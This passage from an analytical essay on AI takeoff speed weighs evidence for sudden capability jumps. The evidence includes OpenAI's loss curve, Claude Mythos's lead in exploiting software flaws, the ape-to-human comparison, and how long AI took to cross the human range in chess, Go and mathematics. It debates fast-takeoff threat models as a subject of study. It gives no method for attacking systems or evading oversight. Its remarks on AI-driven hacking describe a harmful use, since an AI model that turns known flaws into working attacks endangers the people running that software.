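| 12 | 0.156 | 7.1 years | 6.1 years |

Someone who measured a new model every month would first see the loss half a year ahead of its trend, then a full year ahead. They would then adopt the faster trend, following AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprising points in a row, and see no further surprises. Someone who saw only the models at the start and end of the half-year would record a three-year jump. If the two models were about 20 months apart, the same steady fall in loss would count as a ten-year jump.

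Companies test models throughout training and keep some of them private for months, so they are much more likely to see a change in the rate of progress where the public sees a jump. If a company stopped releasing models for a year and a half and then released its best, the public might conclude that AI had jumped when nothing unusual had happened inside the company.

The sevenfold figure is a rough estimate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from a Swedish technology news site, METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio also depends heavily on how slowly the loss was falling before 2026. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year then, the same recent progress would have been only a threefold speed-up.

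### Why the loss began to fall faster

The first explanation to rule out is that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is suspicious of the graph's shape for a related reason. The sample is also all code, so a company could lower this loss by adding more code to its training data, without making its models better at predicting other text.

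A model's loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer method tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If the company didn't correct for this, its older models look slightly too good and the true improvement before 2026 was faster than 0.022 a year, which would make the change of slope smaller. Tokenization couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless the method changed again, so it probably explains at most part of the ratio.

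More computing power alone can't easily explain the change. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so loss usually falls by less and less as models grow. Cotra and Denain therefore note that standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. If every fivefold increase in computation had lowered the loss by 0.022, lowering it by 0.156 would take seven such increases, or nearly 80,000 times as much computation, which no company could manage in a year.

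The faster fall in loss is much easier to explain if OpenAI had a backlog of unused computing power and ideas. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it had both because it had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss began to fall faster at almost exactly that time. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders estimate that these take three or four months.

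gw calls this the explanation to beat, and so far it is the best one. It accounts for the flat years as well as the steep months, it fits the known dates, and it needs no new force. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again.

If AI-assisted research were the main cause, the fall should continue or steepen as the assistants improve. There is some reason to expect this. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that coding agents have therefore more than doubled what an individual researcher there can do. But writing code is only part of research. A model also can't speed up the work that produced it, so an effect on loss should appear some months after the assistants become useful.

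Pachocki himself seems to expect the larger effect later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. That would be an odd way to describe something already under way since February. AI probably helped with the 2026 models, as it now helps with most software, but the loss record can be explained without AI being the main cause.

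Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the graph that would help most, a plot of the same losses against the computation used in training. If the models are still on the old curve, OpenAI simply used more computation. If they are well below it, OpenAI used better methods, and the remaining question is who or what found them.

### When loss and ability part ways

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented it as a reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two curves differ partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had a backlog to work through and Anthropic didn't.

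The sizes of the two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because they come from different text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word. This lowers its loss per token.

A more serious reservation, from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, though Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, but at the rate before 2024, a gain of 22 points would have taken more than two and a half years.

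In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, yet METR sees no break at that time in either the ECI or its own capability index. The 2024 change had appeared in the capability scores but not in the loss, so anyone tracking only one of the two would have missed a change.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that uses many tokens effectively can work through a problem at length, notice a mistake and try another approach. The ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise as models get better at this, even if the loss stays the same. The balance between the two skills has varied among OpenAI's models.

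A steadily rising capability index could hide a change in what drives it. Suppose that in one year better use of tokens adds 13 points to the index and better prediction adds 2. The next year, better use of tokens adds 7 and better prediction adds 8. Prediction now contributes four times as much, but the index rises by 15 points in both years, so its graph has no bend.

The hypothesis requires progress in using tokens to slow down at about the time that progress in prediction speeds up. That might happen if a company moved people and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but otherwise it would be a convenient coincidence. The loss on OpenAI's code might also be a poor guide to what the benchmarks measure. A good test would limit every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have stagnated along with the loss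 until 2025 and risen sharply in 2026.

If it is right, a jump in one ingredient need not cause a jump in the whole. It is more worrying that two ingredients could speed up together, because neither trend by itself would show how much the combination could do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the right token a probability of around one half, but he doesn't know what they will be. When the graph came out, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His objection from the 2021 debate still applies, even with much better data on the loss itself.

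### Mythos and the pace of discovery

Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent recent candidate for a jump in one skill. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it to find a way into a program overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning.

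*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, that is, turning known weaknesses into working attacks. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. By AI Impacts' definition, the lead in exploiting flaws was a real but very small jump, about as large as o1's on the ECI.

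The model's size may explain much of the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic may have made in one step an increase in size that would normally take about a year, and it couldn't keep doing that. The seven months still mattered to the people who had to repair the software, because they had planned for attackers to improve at the usual rate.

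If AI has become much better at finding things out, the world should be making discoveries faster. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in public records up to August. The clearest change was in the number of software flaws disclosed. These are the numbers for four cases, including cURL, a program for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

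| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) |

AI clearly caused much of the rise at OpenSSL, where it found at least 18 of the 39 flaws. At Microsoft, only 1.3 percent of the reports mention AI, although staff may use it without saying so. Some of the increase could come from spending. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos use for finding and fixing flaws, and a large enough search will find more flaws even if the searcher's skill hasn't changed. Attacks have grown much less than disclosures. In one database, known flaws rose by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous half-year, but flaws that attackers had used rose by only 10 percent.

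Mathematics had probably sped up too, though this was harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists of open problems in 2026. Old lists can be poor for detecting a change, since years may pass between solutions. In August, the researchers counted only one solved problem among the seven Millennium Prize problems since the list appeared in 2000, which is too few to show a trend.

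The third group of records, improvements to algorithms, showed no clear acceleration in any of seven cases. For example, the chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. The case closest to AI research is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Competitors have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019. AI has made five credited contributions, but they account for a fairly small share of the gain.

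This is evidence that AI was not yet transforming research on training methods by the summer of 2026, because such a contest should be among the first places where the effect appears. But the best methods may not be public. METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding improvements faster and not disclosing them. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February, but the company didn't publish the figures until nine months later.

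## What the step from apes to humans shows

The records of AI progress cover only a few years and end before takeoff. Human-level intelligence has appeared once before, however, and many people who expect a jump rely on what happened then. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design.
2. The two lineages separated only about six million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.
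3. Humans have nevertheless achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
4. So a small change in a brain's size or design can bring an enormous gain in what it can do.
5. AI may reach the same point, and its abilities would then leap too.

The claims about biology are mostly right, but it is much less clear how much of the gain came from the change in the brain, or whether AI developers would come across such a change as evolution did.

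### Two similar brains

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she gives an average of 86 billion neurons for humans, about what she would expect in any primate brain of that size. She uses the same relationship between brain size and neuron number to predict 28 billion for chimpanzees, whose neurons she had not counted.

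An animal's total number of neurons is a poor guide to its intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, matters more for reasoning. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives Herculano-Houzel's figures for cortical neurons: 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

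Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about two and a half times as many in the cortex. That is a small increase by the standards of AI. The two largest GPT-3 models in the tests of sudden abilities differed in size by a factor of 26. At fivefold growth a year, the computation used to train the largest models triples in about eight months. Neurons and training computation are different, but the comparison helps explain why the argument worries people.

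These numbers are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex, so humans might have one and a half to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Researchers also disagree about how similar the proportions of human and ape brains are. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (most of the cortex) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's team found no such difference in the prefrontal cortex's share of neurons or its relative volume. Cell counts also provide little information about how the neurons connect, so a brain that looks like an enlarged ape brain could still work differently in important ways.

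Slight changes in how genes control growth may have been enough to produce the much larger human brain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on lab-grown brain tissue, in which the cells that produce neurons took 17.5 hours to complete one stage of division in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* similarly traces the brain's size to a few regulators, which let the rapid growth of the fetal brain continue into infancy.

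Even if a bigger brain is easy to grow, it needs more food, which is how Herculano-Houzel explains why other apes did not grow one. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain, with 86 billion, uses 516, roughly a quarter of the body's energy. She thinks our ancestors may have been able to get this much energy only after they learned to cook. If so, brains grew when more energy became available, without requiring a new way to build them. AI also depends on scarce resources, but companies can add chips and power stations year by year.

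### Six million years of fossils

Living chimpanzees and humans look so far apart partly because every species in between is extinct, so comparing the two can't show whether the differences arose gradually or in a jump.

Fossil skulls give some evidence of the stages between apes and modern humans. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* estimates that the earliest members of the human lineage had brains of about 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes, and that the average for our own species peaked at 1,499 millilitres. Brain volume therefore doubled about twice in seven million years. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* had 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion.

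Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 233 specimens from 14 earlier studies and found two periods of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size hardly changed in the long periods before each. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used 285 skulls and allowed for body size and for uncertainty about dates and family trees. It found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later ones, and that the appearance of new species didn't explain the growth.

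Neither pattern is a sudden leap. Gingerich's shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations, and he infers that brain size typically changed about as much from one generation to the next as biologists observe for traits in living populations. In the terms used for AI, his record contains changes of slope. The faster growth in later species would also fit feedback, which Püschel and colleagues suggest might have linked brain size with social life, technology or language. Most fossil dates are too imprecise to rule out a spurt lasting a few thousand years, but the record can be explained without one.

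Ability could still have jumped even though brain size grew gradually. *Homo erectus* had more than 70 percent as many neurons as we do, yet its stone tools changed little over a million years. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a precursor can have most of the ingredients for an ability but show very little of it.

But we can make the same comparison within our own species. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for more than nine-tenths of that time. Two of the three great increases in growth that Hanson counted, farming and industry, came after brains had stopped getting bigger. In Gingerich's record, they even shrink slightly at the end. So most of today's gap between human and chimpanzee achievements arose without further brain growth.

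### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

Testing people before they have learned much from their culture is one way to find out what the brain itself contributes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some tasks.

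| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging combined quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone intended | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children of that age already have brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but they did no better overall on the physical tasks. Their biggest advantage was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills let children develop the other abilities that apes lack. Alternatively, they suggested, the crucial human skill may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because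 the children did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. About 90 percent of the physical tasks could be answered correctly by guessing, compared with a third of the social ones, and guessing narrows differences in scores. If guesses are right half the time, a child who knows the answer on an additional 20 percent of trials will score only 10 percentage points higher than an ape. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did largely as well as apes. Ravens also matched great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Tests that barely separate ravens, monkeys and apes could easily miss a difference in general intelligence between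 apes and children.

The gap between 86 and 10 percent on copying is much harder to dismiss, even though each participant had only three tries. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, but these apes had grown up in close contact with people. Their upbringing also shows that culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees can live among humans without learning nearly as much from them as a child does. Something about the human brain must make that learning possible.

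### What evolution selected for

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees quickly but denies that we should expect AI to do the same. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing technology, doing science or building up knowledge over generations, so natural selection did little to improve these skills. A few simple changes might therefore have improved them a lot, and the skills could advance quickly once they began to matter. Similarly, a distance runner who takes up cycling may improve very fast at first, because years of running have already built most of the necessary fitness.

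Natural selection also can't favor a trait for benefits that will only come later. Shared knowledge can make a whole group far more successful, but selection works mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching things that will help their great-grandchildren.

Developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If a simple change would make a weak AI much more useful, they will want to make it at once. An AI with the overall ability of a chimpanzee should therefore be much more useful than a chimpanzee, and it should arrive well before an AI that matches humans. The history of technology gives this argument some support. AI Impacts found large jumps mostly in features that weren't a product's main purpose, and scientific ability was likewise not the main thing evolution selected for.

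Language models have so far developed much as Christiano expected. GPT-4 had many paying users even though METR estimated that it succeeded only half the time on tasks that take a person five minutes. Such a limited system is useful because people can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this explains why AI might differ from evolution, but not why AI progress should be smooth. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip hand axes, carry water and outwit one another, not to do nuclear physics, yet similar brains later built nuclear reactors. So a modest change in design can apparently add many abilities at once, and developers might come across such a change whatever they were aiming for.

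This is a good objection, because Christiano's account explains when human abilities appeared better than it explains why they were so general. But people could build a reactor only after thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. *Homo sapiens* had the necessary brain 100,000 years ago and was still far from being able to build one. The breadth of human ability shows how much our brains can learn, but it doesn't show that what they can do increased suddenly.

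### Could developers miss something simple too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that evolution missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 percent chance of being true and the second 30 percent.

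If the reply needed both claims and they were independent, it would have only a 15 percent chance of being right. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the whole argument is speculative and leaves out most of what matters. The second claim is also stronger than Christiano needs. Progress will still be fairly smooth if developers miss some improvements for years but find most of the important ones before the possible gain becomes enormous.

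Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45 percent chance that the main one is Christiano's, that selection didn't directly favour culture. He gave 15 percent to cultural skills being too complex for animals without human-like general and social abilities, and 40 percent to culture not being very useful without those abilities. In that last case, the leap wouldn't be due to selection failing to favour something useful, and better-directed selection might also produce one.

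One reason culture might suddenly become useful is that knowledge lasts much longer when people copy it accurately. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on this. If each person teaches a skill to one other, and each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability p, the chain lasts 1/(1 − p) attempts on average.

| Chance that each copy succeeds | Average length of the chain | Chance of surviving 100 copies |
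|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | almost none |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% |

Raising copying accuracy from 90 to 95 percent doubles the length of the chain, and raising it from 95 to 99 percent makes the chain five times as long. A species whose copying improved gradually could therefore go quite abruptly from losing almost everything it discovered to keeping much of it. But the same effect occurs in tests that require every token to be right. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so someone who measured errors would see the change coming. Some skills are also much easier to copy than others. A species would start to keep simple ones, such as cracking nuts, long before it could keep a way of making boats, which would spread the change over time.

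Ngo's stronger point is that developers have overlooked important ideas before. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the networks' limits. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers at least have humans as an example, but they still don't understand human intelligence very well.

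Missing an idea could matter more in AI than in other fields because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Some insights make up for a lack of computation, and these become less valuable as chips get cheaper. Others let a system make better use of computation. If researchers find one of these ten years late, they can immediately apply it with the computing power gained over those ten years, so the jump will be larger. Ngo suspected that insights of the second kind were becoming more common.

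He also questioned whether developers really select for usefulness. They choose the training task, but an automatic process finds the parameters, and they may not be able to specify exactly which abilities they want. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text, and many of its useful abilities were by-products. In this respect, GPT-3 is more like a product of evolution than Christiano's reply suggests. But companies test the results and decide what to build next according to how useful they are. This takes months, while evolution can go millions of years without selecting for a skill that would eventually prove valuable.

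### Has AI already inherited human culture?

If humans pulled ahead mainly because they began to accumulate knowledge, AI is in a very different position from early humans. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope makes this argument against people who expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities. They reason that evolution slowly built a brain that learned much faster than evolution did, and that training might likewise create something inside an AI that improves much faster than training does. Pope replies that animals had been learning quickly for a very long time, but nearly everything they learned died with them because genes couldn't pass it on. He argues that the leap came when humans found another way to hand down their knowledge.

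AI training has never had this problem. A model's parameters store what it learns, and developers can copy them perfectly. Language models also start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have much of what culture gave us. This probably helps explain why they became useful while still lacking many human abilities. It also makes the ape-to-human step a poor guide to what they will do next, because a species can go only once from having almost no culture to having one.

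AI models inherit only part of human culture, because much practical skill never gets written down. They also don't automatically add to it. A model may work out something new during a task, but later models won't benefit unless someone saves it or uses it in training. If millions of AI systems began to build on one another's discoveries as scientists do, their progress could speed up as human progress did. But developers already reuse some of what their models produce, so this change could be gradual.

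Brain-like AGI might be a different case, because a new kind of AI that learned as well as a person could read everything humans have written as soon as it could understand it. Early humans had no such body of writing, so the AI might learn in weeks what took us thousands of years to work out. This is a better argument for a jump than the speed of human evolution, but it still depends on the new system learning much more from the text than language models already do.

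### How much can one event support?

Even if the comparison with AI were sound, it wouldn't tell us how fast to expect AI to improve. We could measure the human leap as a share of the roughly 600 million years since the first animals, then take the same share of the 70 years since AI became a field of research, but the answer would depend on when the leap began.

| Start of the leap | Years ago | Equivalent time in AI |
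|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 8 months |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 13 days |
| Farming | 12,000 | 12 hours |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | 15 minutes |

These figures range from a fast takeoff to a moderate one in Bostrom's terms, and evolution gives us no basis for choosing among them. There is also no good reason to convert the times this way rather than by generations, brain size or computation.

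A single event is also weak evidence of how often such leaps happen. Large brains evolved several times among mammals, including in elephants and whales, but only one line built a civilisation, so most large increases in brain size evidently don't lead to one. We can't even conclude that the human step was likely once apes existed, because only a species that had taken it could ask the question. Even if the step happened on only one suitable planet in a billion, the people on that planet would still find it in their past.

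Ape-level intelligence has evolved more than once, which suggests that it doesn't require an extraordinary accident. Birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, yet ravens, whose brains are very different from those of great apes, score roughly as well on cognitive tests. The evidence is weaker for the step from apes to humans, because there is only one known example of it.

The human case shows that two brains of broadly similar design can lead to hugely different achievements, at least when one of them can draw on a growing culture. This is a reason to take seriously a possible jump from a new kind of AI that learns much better than today's. It is only a weak reason to expect a jump from language models, because they have had human culture to learn from all along. Culture complicates comparisons between living people less, since people who grow up in the same culture can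 still differ greatly in achievement.

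## What differences between people and the design of the brain show

The least and most able people have nearly identical brains, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom concluded that AI would advance from the level of the least able to that of the most able in very little time. Byrnes thinks the design that all human brains share proves that a far more efficient kind of AI is possible, and that its arrival would bring a jump in progress.

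### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues far beyond them. In everyday life, the two people seem to be at opposite ends of the scale. But both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky supposed that any genetic differences between them were minor "engine tweaks". When he showed the diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged much further along the scale.

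Bostrom used the picture to make a forecast in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk. He said it would take many years of hard work to build an AI as clever as a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot. AI would then surpass the best living physicists "a few moments later".

Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's, and he could be right about that however long AI takes to get there. Bostrom's forecast also requires that getting from one brain to another of similar design takes only a short engineering effort.

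Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that this doesn't follow. Grace's analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one with a broken fuel tank might be fixed in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work. Someone whose first home-made car is equally slow could be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Likewise, the brain of a person with a severe cognitive impairment contains most of what makes a genius possible, while an AI with the same test score may lack it. Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead brain long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass those of a living one.

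Harmful mutations could explain why people differ so much in mental ability. Each generation adds new ones while natural selection removes others, so everyone carries some, and people with fewer may think better. This would produce a wide range of ability whether improving on the human brain was easy or nearly impossible, so we can't infer which from the range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considered this explanation because it found Yudkowsky's argument forceful but couldn't reconcile it with how slowly computers had overtaken people in one field after another.

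A reader asked Grace whether AI developers might also have a good design that wasn't working properly. Grace thought it would be strange for a field with so many people working on it to miss such an easy repair, but it does happen. Language models became much better at arithmetic when people prompted them to write out their steps, with no change to the models themselves. Such repairs can cause small jumps, though we can't tell from human brains how many are left to make.

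### Are bigger brains cleverer?

If a slightly bigger brain made a person much cleverer, developers might expect sudden gains from making their models bigger. Researchers have measured the correlation between brain size and test scores in tens of thousands of people. A correlation is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together in an exact straight line.

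The first study to use brain scans reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence in healthy men, but later studies mostly found much lower figures. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many other choices of data and method, most reasonable choices gave a figure in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 British adults aged 44 to 81.

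Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so brain size accounts for only 6 to 8 percent of the differences in scores. Even when Cox and colleagues combined several measures of the brain's grey and white matter, these accounted for 5.4 percent of the differences among middle-aged people and 13.6 percent among older people.

But the relationship is steeper than those percentages suggest, because human brains don't differ much in size. The average volume in the British sample was about 1,170 millilitres, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 110. A brain that is larger by one standard deviation, a little under 10 percent, goes with a score about 4 IQ points higher. If the relationship stayed linear far beyond the range of human brain sizes, doubling the volume would add roughly 40 to 50 points, enough to take an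 average person into the top half of one percent.

That extrapolation assumes that brain size causes the difference in scores, which is doubtful. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. At the same rate, men would score about 6 points higher, yet average scores differ little or not at all. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of this research, suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size. Also, good health in childhood might produce both a larger brain and a better score.

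Bigger brains tend to go with higher scores, but most of the gap between ordinary people and geniuses must come from something else. Even in the optimistic extrapolation, ability rises steadily with brain size, without a sudden jump.

### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

The history of AI is a more direct test of Bostrom's forecast. AI Impacts looked up when programs first played various games as well as a human beginner and when they overtook the best human. The table also includes a rough estimate for mathematics, based on language models.

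| Skill | About beginner level | About the best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Mathematics | 2020 | 2026 | about 6 |

The early dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on American television in 1956, but nobody recorded how well it played. By 1962 it had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. The end date is 1994, although the program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. It drew six games with him that year before he withdrew because he had cancer.

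Chess has the best record, because Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. Beginners have about 800 points, average players have 1,500, and the best player ever reached 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces the first complete program to 1957 and estimates its rating at about 800, though on weak evidence. Programs therefore seem to have spent almost no time below the human range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the leading program on the Swedish list at 1,631 points by 1984. Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006, and the best program had 3,558 in 2020.

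These figures work out to about 31 points a year from beginner to average player, 58 from average player to world champion, and 47 beyond that. Progress was somewhat faster in the upper half of the human range, but programs still took 22 years to get through it, and they didn't speed up as they passed the best human. This is very different from Bostrom's picture, in which nearly all the time goes into reaching the bottom of the range.

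Progress in computer Go was slow for the field as a whole but very fast at the end. The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. A new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that the newer program went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of a training run.

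A single program can therefore cross the top of the human range in about a day, even if people need decades to work out how to build it. Whether the public sees a jump depends on how good earlier programs were. Weaker Go programs had been improving for decades, so the jump in Go amounted to only a few years of progress.

Some of the slow cases are recent. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for the computer game StarCraft took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level. Programs that classify photographs took only three years, but they covered a much narrower range, from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

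AI progressed faster in mathematics than in the games. Language models went from three-digit addition in 2020 to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By August 2026, METR had counted three problems from well-known lists of open problems that AI had helped solve that year. These dates are only a rough guide, because calculators could already add in 1970, and helping solve three open problems doesn't make a system better than every mathematician at everything.

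Growing investment probably explains much of the difference, since budgets for early chess and draughts programs did not grow as fast as those for AI today. Greenblatt expects that around the level of top humans, each tenfold increase in computation will move an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. He puts the best human about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. If his rate held over that whole range, going from the median to the best human would require about 5,600 times as much computation. If computation grew fivefold a year, that would happen in about five and a half years. With the steeper returns he infers for Go, of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would take between one and a half and three years.

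Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but added that AI had still crossed it in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years. He has a point, because for most of that history no program could hold a sensible conversation, and the games are weak evidence of general ability. But five years is much longer than Bostrom's "few moments", and long enough for people to release and study many weaker models.

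The human-range argument might still apply to an AI that learned as brains do. Language models learn by imitating what people have written, and the internet holds far more ordinary writing than work of genius. Imitation could therefore take a model quickly to a middling level and then help much less. If so, language models progress slowly through the upper part of the human range because good examples are scarce, and an AI that learned as brains do might not slow down there.

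### The cortex as proof of a better method

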